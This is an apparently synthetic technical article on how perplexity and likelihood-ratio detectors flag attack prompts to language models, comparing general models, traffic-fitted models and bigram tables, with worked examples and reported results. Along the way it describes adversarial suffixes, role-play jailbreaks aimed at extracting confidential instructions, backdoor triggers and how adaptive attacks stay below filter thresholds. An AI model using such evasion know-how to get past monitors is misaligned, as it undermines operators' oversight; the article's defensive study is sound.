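# Choosing the reference distribution for likelihood-based anomaly detectors in AI safety monitoring

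## What the detector computes and where the reference enters

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ from what is considered normal. In AI safety monitoring, the observations are inputs to an AI system, most often the prompts that people and programs send to a large language model. The operator wants an alarm when an input is an attack or falls outside the system's intended use. A likelihood-based detector uses a model, usually another language model, to assign the input a probability. It flags the input if that probability is too low, either in absolute terms or relative to the probability that a second model assigns.

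The idea is older than language models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) treated unfamiliar input as an important source of error in neural networks and tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. An input is improbable only under a particular model fitted to particular data. That model, or the sample of text that stands in for it, is the reference distribution. The choice of reference largely determines which legitimate users the detector flags and which attacks it misses.

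### From tokens to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Where is my card" the probabilities 0.02, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The probability of the whole message is their product, 0.0001. Such products shrink quickly as text gets longer, so detectors use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability. Here the NLL is 9.2, using natural logarithms. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models are trained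 by minimising this quantity, so standard software already computes it.

A long text has a lower probability than a short one almost regardless of content, so detectors usually divide the NLL by the number of tokens. The average in the example is 2.3 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL. Here it is 10, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens at each step. Perplexity and average NLL always rank texts in the same order.

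Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short anomalous stretch. If 100 ordinary tokens have a mean NLL of 3.0 and an attacker appends ten strange ones with a mean of 9.0, the mean for the whole prompt rises only to about 3.5. Windowed perplexity avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest score. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) splits the user's text into non-overlapping windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens and scores each window by its mean NLL. With ten-token windows, the prompt above would score 9.0.

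The detector scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises the false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags. A common summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But an operator runs a detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different error rates at the thresholds used in practice. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

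### Four targets, improbable in different ways

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make the model comply when it should refuse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, describe the pioneering method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It computes promising substitutes for each token of the suffix, tries a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats. The search does not reward readability, so a request with such a suffix might resemble this harmless imitation: "What is my balance }] lantern ;; Sieben describ+ oddly". Almost any language model would assign such a string a low probability, and Yi and colleagues note that perplexity filters reject it easily. They also describe AutoDAN, a later method that optimises for readability as well as attack success, so its suffixes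 pass the same filters.

Suffixes are one way to jailbreak a model, that is, to make it give a response its safety training should prevent. Semantic jailbreaks do this in fluent language, through role play or persuasion. For example, someone might ask a bank's assistant to play an actor who is playing a branch manager with no rules, and to recite the assistant's confidential instructions in character. The request is unremarkable English and is improbable only as something a bank's customer would write. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter tested against semantic jailbreaks flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five threshold settings, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks.

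A backdoor trigger is a phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour an attacker has planted in the model. An assistant might answer normally until a message contains "greetings from the blue lighthouse", and from then on reply in rhyme. The attacker has reason to pick a phrase other users will rarely type, since accidental activation could expose the backdoor. The trigger is then rare in the system's traffic, though its words may be common and its grammar correct.

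An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the inputs for which the developers built or tuned the system, and it need not be malicious. For a bank's assistant, a request for a pancake recipe is OOD because of its topic. A question in Finnish about a lost card is OOD because of its language if the developers worked only with English.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes low-level from semantic anomalies, and the distinction applies to all four targets. Low-level anomalies, such as typing errors, are visible in the surface of the data. Semantic anomalies, such as a review posted under the wrong product, differ only in meaning, and on the surface they can be more similar to normal examples than normal examples are to one another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model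 likelihood with methods that rely on a classifier's confidence, across 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better where the background of the text had shifted and worse where the meaning had. Those experiments predate today's large models, but the pattern fits the perplexity filter's failure to flag fluent jailbreaks.

### The best test compares two distributions

If an operator knows both distributions that an observation could come from, statistics gives a precise answer about which score to use. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered tests for deciding which of two known distributions produced an observation. Such a test can reject the first distribution when it is true, or accept it when the second is true. They compared the choice between these errors to whether it is worse for a court to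 convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Mathematics cannot settle that choice, but once someone has fixed the rate of the first error, it can be used to find the test that makes the second as rare as possible.

Their lemma, put in terms of monitoring, runs as follows. Let p_normal be the distribution of legitimate inputs and p_anomalous that of anomalous ones. Among all detectors with a given false positive rate, none catches more anomalies than the one that flags an input when the likelihood ratio

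p_anomalous(x) / p_normal(x)

exceeds a threshold. The proof is short. Take any rival detector with the same false positive rate. Wherever the rival flags an input that the ratio test passes, the ratio is low, so each unit of false alarms buys few detections. Wherever the ratio test flags and the rival does not, each unit buys more. Since both spend the same total on false alarms, the ratio test comes out at least level. This holds at every false positive rate, and so, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, observe, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

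The probability that an input is an attack depends on the same likelihood ratio, LR. If a share α of all inputs are attacks, Bayes' rule gives this probability as 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR)). The probability rises with the ratio, so ranking inputs by either one gives the same order. When attacks are rare, even an input with a high ratio is unlikely to be an attack. For example, if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a prompt with a ratio of 100 has a 9% chance of being one.

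Neyman and Pearson doubted that a low probability under a single hypothesis could count as evidence against it at all. An example from Zhang and Wischik shows why the second distribution matters. Suppose the normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies follow a much narrower curve around the same mean. A model that has learned the normal curve perfectly will give the anomalies a *higher* average likelihood than the normal data, because they all sit near the peak. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average NLL is 0.92, compared with 1.42 for normal data. An alarm for low likelihood would catch practically none of them. An alarm that triggers when the likelihood ratio (anomaly density over normal density) exceeds 1 flags everything within about 0.22 of zero, which catches 97% of the anomalies at a false positive rate of 17%.

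Similar cases occur with real data. Zhang and Wischik cite an experiment in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers from another dataset than to the photographs. Zhang and Wischik consider this ordinary probability, although many researchers took it for a paradox of deep learning. They add that a region can have high density and still contain hardly any samples. Something similar can happen with text. A prompt that repeats one sentence fifty times is strange, but a language model can predict the later copies almost perfectly, so the average NLL is very low.

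The lemma identifies the best test against one specified alternative. In one of their examples, Neyman and Pearson tested the spread of a population with a known mean. If the alternative was a smaller spread, the best test rejected samples close to the mean, and if it was a larger spread, the best test rejected samples far from it. When alternatives require different tests in this way, no test is best against all of them, and the statistician has to compromise. This matters a great deal for monitoring because an operator who wants to detect both garbled suffixes and fluent role play faces much the same problem.

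### What a single model assumes about anomalies

Nobody knows the true p_anomalous for attacks on a language model. Many detectors use only one model and flag inputs that are improbable under it, which implicitly assumes a form for p_anomalous. Zhang and Wischik trace the argument to Bishop, who suggested taking p_anomalous to be a constant for want of anything better. A constant expresses the idea that anomalies are spread widely over the space of possible inputs. The ratio is then a constant divided by p_normal(x), so ranking inputs by it is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the normal model.

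For text, a uniform reference model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of 1/50,000, or an NLL of 10.8, regardless of the preceding tokens. The per-token log-likelihood ratio is therefore the average NLL under the normal model minus 10.8. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking, so a perplexity filter is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test in which the alternative hypothesis is that tokens are drawn uniformly at random.

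Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, argued that a density is always relative to a reference distribution, so the choice of reference defines what counts as an anomaly as much as the threshold does. They criticized many popular algorithms for assuming a uniform reference without stating it. They also proved that finding the low-density region is equivalent to classifying normal data against samples from the reference distribution. With a uniform reference, the detector is in effect a classifier of normal data against noise. Ruff and colleagues defended the uniform reference as a default when nothing is known about the anomalies, but noted that a more informed assumption can do better if it is accurate. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that the usual advice, to estimate the normal region directly and skip the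 classifier, did not carry over to deep image detectors when the stand-in anomalies were natural images.

Uniform noise is a poor guess at what most anomalies in language look like. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually produce any given text but hardly ever produces language. People who send jailbreaks, off-topic questions or recipes write in sentences. Uniform noise is a reasonable guess for unreadable adversarial suffixes, which are the anomalies that perplexity filters detect well.

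Zhang and Wischik call any stand-in for the unknown distribution an OOD proxy, and they show that a range of methods with quite different motivations differ mainly in their choice of proxy. Some researchers fit the second model to unrelated data. Others train it on a corrupted copy of the training data that keeps the background but loses the content. One group compares an image's log-likelihood with the length of its compressed file, which amounts to using a proxy that favours simple images. In each case the ratio cancels what the two distributions share, so the score depends on how they differ.

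Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principle, whereas others had presented it as a patch for a failing method. They are right about the ratio's form, but its guarantee requires the true p_anomalous. A detector that uses a proxy has the guarantee only against anomalies that follow the proxy. They leave open which proxies work against many kinds of anomaly at once, and an attacker who knows the proxy has an incentive to write something that does not resemble it.

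### Three choices under one name

Writers use the word "reference" for different things, which causes confusion. Steinwart and colleagues use "reference distribution" for the background against which they measure the density of normal data. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, the "reference model" is LLaMA-2-7B, the language model whose token probabilities supply the scores. An operator makes three separate choices.

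The normal model represents expected, legitimate inputs. It may be a general language model, in which case "normal" means roughly "resembles internet text", or it may be fitted to the system's own traffic. What counts as normal depends on context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a day below freezing, which is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in the Antarctic. Their review also warns about contamination, in which the training data includes undetected anomalies and the model learns to treat them as normal. For example, if a bank fits a model to last year's logs, the model will treat any undetected attacks in those logs as normal.

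The comparison model represents what anomalous inputs might look like. A detector without one implicitly uses the uniform distribution instead. Experiments with likelihood ratios between two language models test how much a better comparison model improves detection.

The calibration set is a sample of legitimate inputs used to set the threshold. Operators usually score the sample and choose a threshold at which, say, 1% of it would raise an alarm. An unrepresentative sample can make the false positive rate differ from the target even when the models are sound. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers write in Finnish, the calibration set contains only English, and every Finnish message scores above the threshold. The operator expects a false positive rate of 1% but gets about 3%, and two thirds of the false alarms come from Finnish speakers.

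That example also depends on a decision that no model can make. Ruff and colleagues mention a distinction between an anomaly, which comes from a different process (a dog among cats), an outlier, which is a rare case of the normal (an unusual breed of cat), and a novelty, which belongs to a normal that has changed (a new breed). They then drop the distinction because, they argue, the detection methods are essentially the same. It still matters for a monitor, because a jailbreak is an anomaly and a Finnish customer is an outlier, and a low likelihood does not tell them apart.

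### A worked example: the bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's assistant answers questions about accounts and cards. The operator has a general language model, G, and a model fitted to the bank's own traffic, B. The invented figures below give the average NLL per token for four prompts. The last column is the NLL under B minus the NLL under G, which is the per-token log-likelihood ratio with B as the normal model and G as the comparison model.

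| Prompt | G | B | B minus G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about a card | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| The same question in Finnish | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Request with a garbled suffix | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| Fluent role-play jailbreak | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

G ranks the suffix as most suspicious, followed by the Finnish question, the ordinary question and the jailbreak. The jailbreak comes last because it is smooth, conventional prose. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the other three prompts.

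Under B, the jailbreak now scores higher than the ordinary question, because bank customers seldom write role play. The Finnish question still scores higher than the jailbreak, because an unfamiliar language raises the NLL of almost every token, while an unfamiliar kind of request in English raises it for only some.

The difference ranks the jailbreak first. G gives its tokens, on average, about 5.5 times the probability that B does (the exponential of 1.7), as one would expect of text that is ordinary English but unusual in banking. The garbled suffix, which ranked first in both other lists, drops to 0.2, below the Finnish question, because both models give it almost equally low probability. With a uniform comparison model, the suffix would have stayed first.

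Suppose the operator counts the suffix and the jailbreak as anomalous and the two questions as legitimate. Of the four pairs of an anomalous and a legitimate prompt, G ranks two correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, while B and the difference each rank three correctly, for 0.75. B wrongly ranks the jailbreak below the Finnish question, and the difference wrongly ranks the suffix below it. If the operator decides that Finnish is outside the assistant's remit and counts that question as anomalous too, B and the difference both reach an AUROC of 1 without any change to either model.

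With these numbers, the operator could also run two alarms, one that fires when the NLL under B exceeds 7 and one that fires when the difference exceeds 1.3. Together they catch both attacks and do not flag the Finnish customer. However, the operator must calibrate a second threshold, which adds its own false alarms, and an attacker who knows both rules can still look for a prompt that stays below both thresholds.

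## Scoring prompts with one general language model

The simplest likelihood-based detector, a perplexity filter, uses a general language model as its only reference. It runs each prompt through the model, reduces the token probabilities to one number, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks and no record of the system's own traffic beyond a calibration set.

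### From a prompt to an alarm

The scoring model computes an NLL for each token in a single pass over the prompt. A whole-prompt filter uses these values to compute one perplexity for the entire prompt, and a windowed filter uses them to find the highest perplexity of any short stretch.

The two can disagree completely about a long prompt. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, point out that some jailbreaks combine a fluent template of about 500 tokens with a suffix of about 25, and that the template then dominates the average. Suppose the fluent text has a mean NLL of 2.5 per token and the garbled string a mean of 9.0. The average for the whole prompt is

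(500 × 2.5 + 25 × 9.0) / 525 = 2.81

which is a perplexity of 16.6, against 12.2 for the fluent text alone. Plenty of innocent prompts score higher. A short question with a mean NLL of 3.5 has a perplexity of 33. If the same string followed a 15-token request with that mean, the whole prompt would have a perplexity of about 1,030. A ten-token window inside the string scores about 8,100 in either case.

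It also matters where the windows start. Some filters cut the prompt into fixed chunks. Mura and colleagues instead slide the window along one token at a time and take

score(x) = max over t of exp((NLL_t + … + NLL_t+W−1) / W)

where W is the window length. With fixed chunks, a ten-token string can straddle a boundary and leave five of its tokens on each side. With the figures above, the worst chunk then has a mean NLL of 5.75 and a perplexity of 314, while a sliding window still finds 8,100. A string of 19 tokens or more always fills at least one fixed chunk of ten. Sliding adds almost no cost, since the filter already has the NLL of every token.

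With windows, long legitimate prompts are more likely to trigger an alarm than short ones, because each window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If one ordinary window in a thousand exceeded it, independently of the others, a filter with fixed ten-token windows would flag 0.2% of 20-token prompts but 4.9% of 500-token prompts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids choosing a window length by evaluating each token using its own perplexity and that of its neighbours.

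### The first two filters

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix search described earlier, appeared in July 2023. Within two months, two groups had tested perplexity filters against it.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran the suffix search against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and collected 1,407 prompts built on 67 harmful requests. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven public sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and Python tasks.

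Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these ordinary prompts were single words or short phrases from conversations, especially ones containing non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. One-token replies such as "continue" and "thanks" had no defined perplexity, because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict from. Such replies make sense only after the earlier turns of the conversation, which the filter did not score.

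Short prompts are a problem because one surprising token has a large effect on the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137, rising to 1,045 when the last word is misspelled as "goodd". Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single threshold for their data was about 1,000, so this typo alone would have triggered an alarm.

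To fix this, they took length into account. The attack prompts were fairly long, since each consisted of a complete request and a suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with enormous perplexities were very short. They trained LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, on perplexity and token count, and it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in held-out data. The F2 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms but gives more weight to the misses, rose from 87.2% with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 to 94.2% with the classifier. Together, the reported scores and counts imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts.

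This result is impressive but narrow, because all the suffixes came from one program at its default settings and the test attacks came from the same batch as the training attacks. Training the classifier on attacks also replaced the assumption that anomalies are uniform noise with, in effect, a description of one kind of anomaly at one typical length. The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set.

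In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used the defended model to score the prompts it received. They tested five open chat models of six or seven billion parameters, using one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored fixed windows of ten tokens. The windowed filter caught every suffix attack. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four.

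They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. Their calibration set therefore contained no legitimate inputs at all, and the filter passed every harmful request that came without a suffix. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to detect the suffix and left refusals to the model. But the method puts no limit on the false positive rate. They measured that rate afterwards on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions:

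| Scoring and defended model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| MPT-Chat | 8% | 7% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 3% | 4% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

Jain and colleagues called the loss of one ordinary query in ten "untenable" and suggested that an alarm trigger further defences instead of a refusal. They did not break the false alarms down by type of instruction. The calibration set is a likely cause of these alarms, because AdvBench requests resemble one another (most are a single imperative sentence), so an ordinary instruction with unusual content or formatting can easily score higher than all of them. Each model had its own threshold, so the differences between rows reflect the thresholds as well as the models.

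Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the suffix search rewarded low perplexity as well as compliance. The search could get past the whole-prompt filter, but it had difficulty finding strings that passed the windowed filter and still worked as jailbreaks. They attributed this to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023 and warned that better ones might appear. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) reported that almost all of its prompts adapted to a perplexity filter had lower perplexity than any natural prompt.

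### Choosing the scoring model

A small, older model such as GPT-2 needs little compute, so it can run beside any system. But it was trained mainly on English web pages, so only a narrow range of text counts as normal. It can also process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the operator must cut longer prompts or score them in pieces. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, the detection of machine-written text. Its detector did worse on multilingual text and on text altered to evade detection when it used GPT-2 instead of GPT-Neo, a somewhat larger model with more varied training data. The false positive rate rose by about six percentage points. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's weaker and less stable probability estimates outside English. If so, a bank that scores prompts with GPT-2 should expect extra false alarms when customers write in Finnish.

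Using the defended model saves money because it has to process the prompt anyway. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on attacks that hide instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, notes that a well-built filter might therefore need no extra computation. In the report, perplexity thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, and an assistant for programmers would see such content constantly.

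However, a good assistant can be poor at scoring prompts. Mura and colleagues had each defended model score its own prompts with a ten-token sliding window. The filter stopped all the otherwise successful suffix attacks on several models and none on another. One plausible reason is that developers tune chat models to write good replies, which does not require accurate probabilities for what users type.

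A separate scoring model requires an additional pass over every prompt, but the operator can choose it solely for how well it detects attacks. At a fixed FPR of 0.5%, Mura and colleagues found that the average success rate of suffix attacks after filtering ranged from 0% to about 31%, roughly the rate with no filter, depending only on the scoring model. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the calibration set contained 600 harmless prompts. An FPR of 0.5% corresponds to three of them, so one odd prompt could shift a threshold noticeably. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole range, since most of the 13 scoring models brought the success rate to zero or nearly zero.

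A scoring model can miss garbled attacks even if it gives them high perplexity. If it also gives a few legitimate prompts very high perplexity, the threshold must rise to let them through, and it may rise above the attacks' scores. A stronger model could narrow the range of legitimate scores by predicting code or Finnish better. It would also predict fluent jailbreaks better, so any improvement in detection would be limited to garbled text.

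Thresholds do not carry over from one scoring model to another. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same probability, with a total NLL of 40, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 16. The average NLLs per token are then 4.0 and 2.5, and the perplexities are 55 and 12. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different language models are neither comparable nor interpretable, and proposes a filter based on word-pair counts instead.

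Claims that an attack is stealthy have the same problem. Yi and colleagues observe that attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, whereas defenders more often use one strong model for all prompts. Low perplexity under the target model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt would pass a filter that uses a different model.

### Text that is too probable

An alarm for high perplexity treats the most predictable prompt as the safest. Alon and Kamfonas's data included strange prompts with perplexities below 18. Some still contained the placeholder of twenty exclamation marks from which the suffix search starts. They scored low because, after a few exclamation marks, GPT-2 gives a high probability to another. These prompts were harmless, and Alon and Kamfonas set them aside, but they show that plainly abnormal text can be highly probable.

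Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with an average NLL of 0.105 per toss, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 runs. Most runs contain around ten tails, and a run with exactly ten has an average NLL of 0.325, which is the coin's entropy (its expected NLL per toss). Anyone who sees 100 heads in a row has good reason to doubt that the coin lands heads only 90% of the time, although no other sequence is more probable. Almost all samples fall in the typical set, which consists of the sequences whose average NLL is close to the entropy. The all-heads sequence is outside this set because its average NLL is too low.

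*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that this explains cases like the house-number pictures mentioned earlier. The paper proposed a test based on the distribution of likelihoods that a model produces, and the test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

For prompts, a simple version works as follows. The operator computes the average NLL of each prompt in the calibration set and takes the mean of these values, H. The filter then flags a new prompt x if

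|NLL(x) − H| > ε

where the operator chooses ε to give an acceptable FPR. With H = 3.5 and ε = 2.5, the filter flags perplexities above 403 and also those below 2.7. Take the earlier example of a sentence repeated fifty times. If the first copy has a mean NLL of 3.5 and the others 0.05, the average for the prompt is 0.12. A one-sided filter would rank it among the safest prompts of the day, while the two-sided filter flags it.

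The lower limit can also cause false alarms, such as when a customer pastes in a standard contract or a famous speech that the scoring model has nearly memorised. Later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict, so long prompts tend to score lower than short ones, and one value of H for all lengths will suit neither group well. The limits in this example would also miss the exclamation marks, because a perplexity just below 18 corresponds to an average NLL of about 2.9, well inside the permitted range. Applying a lower limit to each window would expose the repeated stretch more clearly but cause more false alarms on lists and tables.

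A two-sided test would also make it harder to evade the filter with extremely low scores like those Kim and colleagues observed. But an attacker who knows both limits can still aim for a score between them, and a fluent jailbreak may fall in that range without any effort.

### Fluent jailbreaks and the 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of input-side defences, gives the most direct evidence on that point. The auditors collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They tested each one on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters at five threshold settings, using a ten-token sliding window, which produced the 3,000 records. Before looking at the results, they predicted in writing that the filter would flag almost nothing at any threshold. As reported earlier, it flagged nothing at all.

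The 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct prompts, each repeated thirty times, so they are not independent trials. If the filter could detect 3% of such prompts, a random sample of 100 would still produce no alarms about one time in twenty. But a detection rate of a few percent would be of little use. The auditors used jailbreaks already in circulation and did not adapt them, so attackers did not need to know about the filter to evade it.

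The models themselves provided most of the limited protection. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defence. The other two accounted for about nine tenths of the 346 jailbreaks that succeeded with the filter in place.

The audit's collection contained no suffix attacks, so the results do not confirm that this installation would have caught the strings that perplexity filters were designed for. The auditors also did not measure how many ordinary prompts the filter would flag.

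They describe the outcome as "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". The deployment failure occurs when an operator treats a filter for garbled text as a general defence against jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas built their filter to catch machine-generated suffixes and stated that it did not detect handwritten jailbreaks. A design failure would mean that the filter missed the suffixes it was built to catch.

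The distinction is fair to the designers, but better settings would not solve the problem. According to the audit, the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below the range of benign prompts. As with the role-play jailbreak in the bank example, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag most legitimate traffic, so detecting them by likelihood requires a different reference.

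## Scoring prompts with word-pair counts from a known corpus

When a neural language model gives a prompt a low probability, nobody can trace that score to specific training text, and often the developer has not published the text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, ICML 2025) instead models normal text with a much cruder bigram model, a table of how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of public text. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, which in English are often whole words.

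The study mainly aimed to compare attacks fairly. Earlier papers had reported success rates for jailbreaks that differed greatly in readability, so Boreiko and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if its text was likely enough to occur in natural writing. This rule is a perplexity filter with a new reference distribution, and an operator can also use it as a detector.

### From counts to an alarm

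A bigram model predicts each token from the previous one alone. The obvious estimate of the probability that b follows a is the count of the pair ab divided by the count of a. But any pair missing from the corpus would then have probability zero and give the prompt an infinite perplexity, and legitimate users do type pairs that a trillion tokens happen to lack. The study therefore uses add-one smoothing, which adds one to the count of every possible pair:

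p(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

C is a count in the corpus, and V is the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for the study's Llama 2 tokenizer. Adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 for each preceding token.

The score is the perplexity over a sliding window of eight tokens. The filter raises an alarm when the score exceeds 38,276, a threshold with a nominal false positive rate of 0.1% on natural text.

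An example with invented counts shows what it takes to reach that figure. Suppose "is" occurs 5 billion times and "is my" 20 million times. The pair has a probability of 0.004 and an NLL of 5.5. Suppose "my" occurs a billion times and "Sieben" never follows it. The probability of "my Sieben" is 1 / 1,000,032,000, for an NLL of 20.7. If a window contributes eight pairs, each as ordinary as the first or as strange as the second, its score depends on how many are strange:

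| Unseen pairs out of eight | Average NLL | Perplexity | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 250 | No |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1,670 | No |
| 2 | 9.3 | 11,200 | No |
| 3 | 11.2 | 74,800 | Yes |

One misplaced token, such as a typo or an odd name, usually creates two rare pairs, one with each neighbour. With these figures, the filter passes a window with one such token but flags a window with two in a row, which create three rare pairs. It also flags a garbled suffix, because almost all of the suffix's pairs are rare.

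A model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, and the threshold is higher than that. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a window is flagged when this uniform model gives it at least 4.2 times the probability that the table does. Scores this extreme are possible because the corpus has many examples of what follows a very common token, so a token that never follows it there gets a probability far below 1/32,000.

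Pairs are about the longest sequences that simple counting can handle. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about a billion pairs, so a trillion-token corpus contains nearly a thousand observations per possible pair on average. The same vocabulary allows about 33 trillion triples, or 33 for every token in the corpus. Many ordinary triples would be missing, so the scores would depend mostly on the smoothing.

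The drawback is that the table only has information about adjacent tokens. "I want to be in the same time is not a good idea of the" is nonsense, but a bigram model gives it a good score because the word pairs are familiar. Fluent jailbreaks, which already defeat general perplexity filters, are unlikely to score badly either. An advantage of this short memory is that a bigram model, unlike a neural one, gives a sentence repeated fifty times roughly the same score as the sentence alone.

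### Tracing an alarm to its source

The counts come from Dolma, a public corpus. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) assembled it from web pages, code, social media, papers and books, and released the text with the tools they used to clean it. The bigram study used seven of its sources. By the token counts in the Allen Institute for AI's catalogue (*Dolma*, 2023), 53% of that material is filtered web pages from the RefinedWeb collection, 31% is computer code and 9% is Reddit. The rest is scientific preprints, StackExchange questions and answers, out-of-copyright books, and web pages that Wikipedia cites.

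A pair's corpus count is the sum of its counts in each source, so keeping those counts separate shows where the pair comes from. A reviewer looking at an alarm can list the rare pairs in the flagged window and find, for example, that one never occurs in the corpus and another occurs forty times, always in code. Boreiko and colleagues used this property to study attacks and found that effective jailbreaks rely on infrequent pairs, some absent from real text and others typical of particular sources such as Reddit or code.

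A neural filter can also show which tokens were improbable, but not why, because each token's score depends on the whole preceding context and billions of parameters, and doesn't correspond to any entry in the training data. With the word-pair table, a reviewer can find the counts that caused a false alarm and determine what would have to change to prevent it.

The operator can make that change without training anything. Suppose a token occurs a billion times, 300 million of them in code, and another token follows it 1,000 times, always in code. The NLL of that pair is 13.8. If a bank with no programmers among its customers removes the code counts, the pair becomes unseen and its NLL rises to 20.4. An assistant for programmers would keep those counts, and this reference should suit it better than GPT-2 does because nearly a third of the material is code. In either case the operator must set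 the threshold again, because the scores of legitimate prompts change too.

Scoring a prompt only requires table lookups, so it doesn't need a graphics processor. A full table with eight bytes for every possible pair would take about 8 gigabytes, and most systems could store it more compactly by leaving out the zeros. The scores also mean the same thing whichever model the filter protects.

The fixed corpus draws on seven sources whose cut-off dates run from February to July 2023, according to the Allen Institute for AI. Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared in July 2023, so few if any of its published suffixes can have entered the counts as normal text. A newer neural model may well have been trained on dozens of papers that print them. But names and expressions that came into use after mid-2023 will contain word pairs that are rare in the table.

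### Who gets rejected

Boreiko and colleagues ran the same queries through the filter in English and a dozen other languages. Some of the results are striking:

| Language of the query | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

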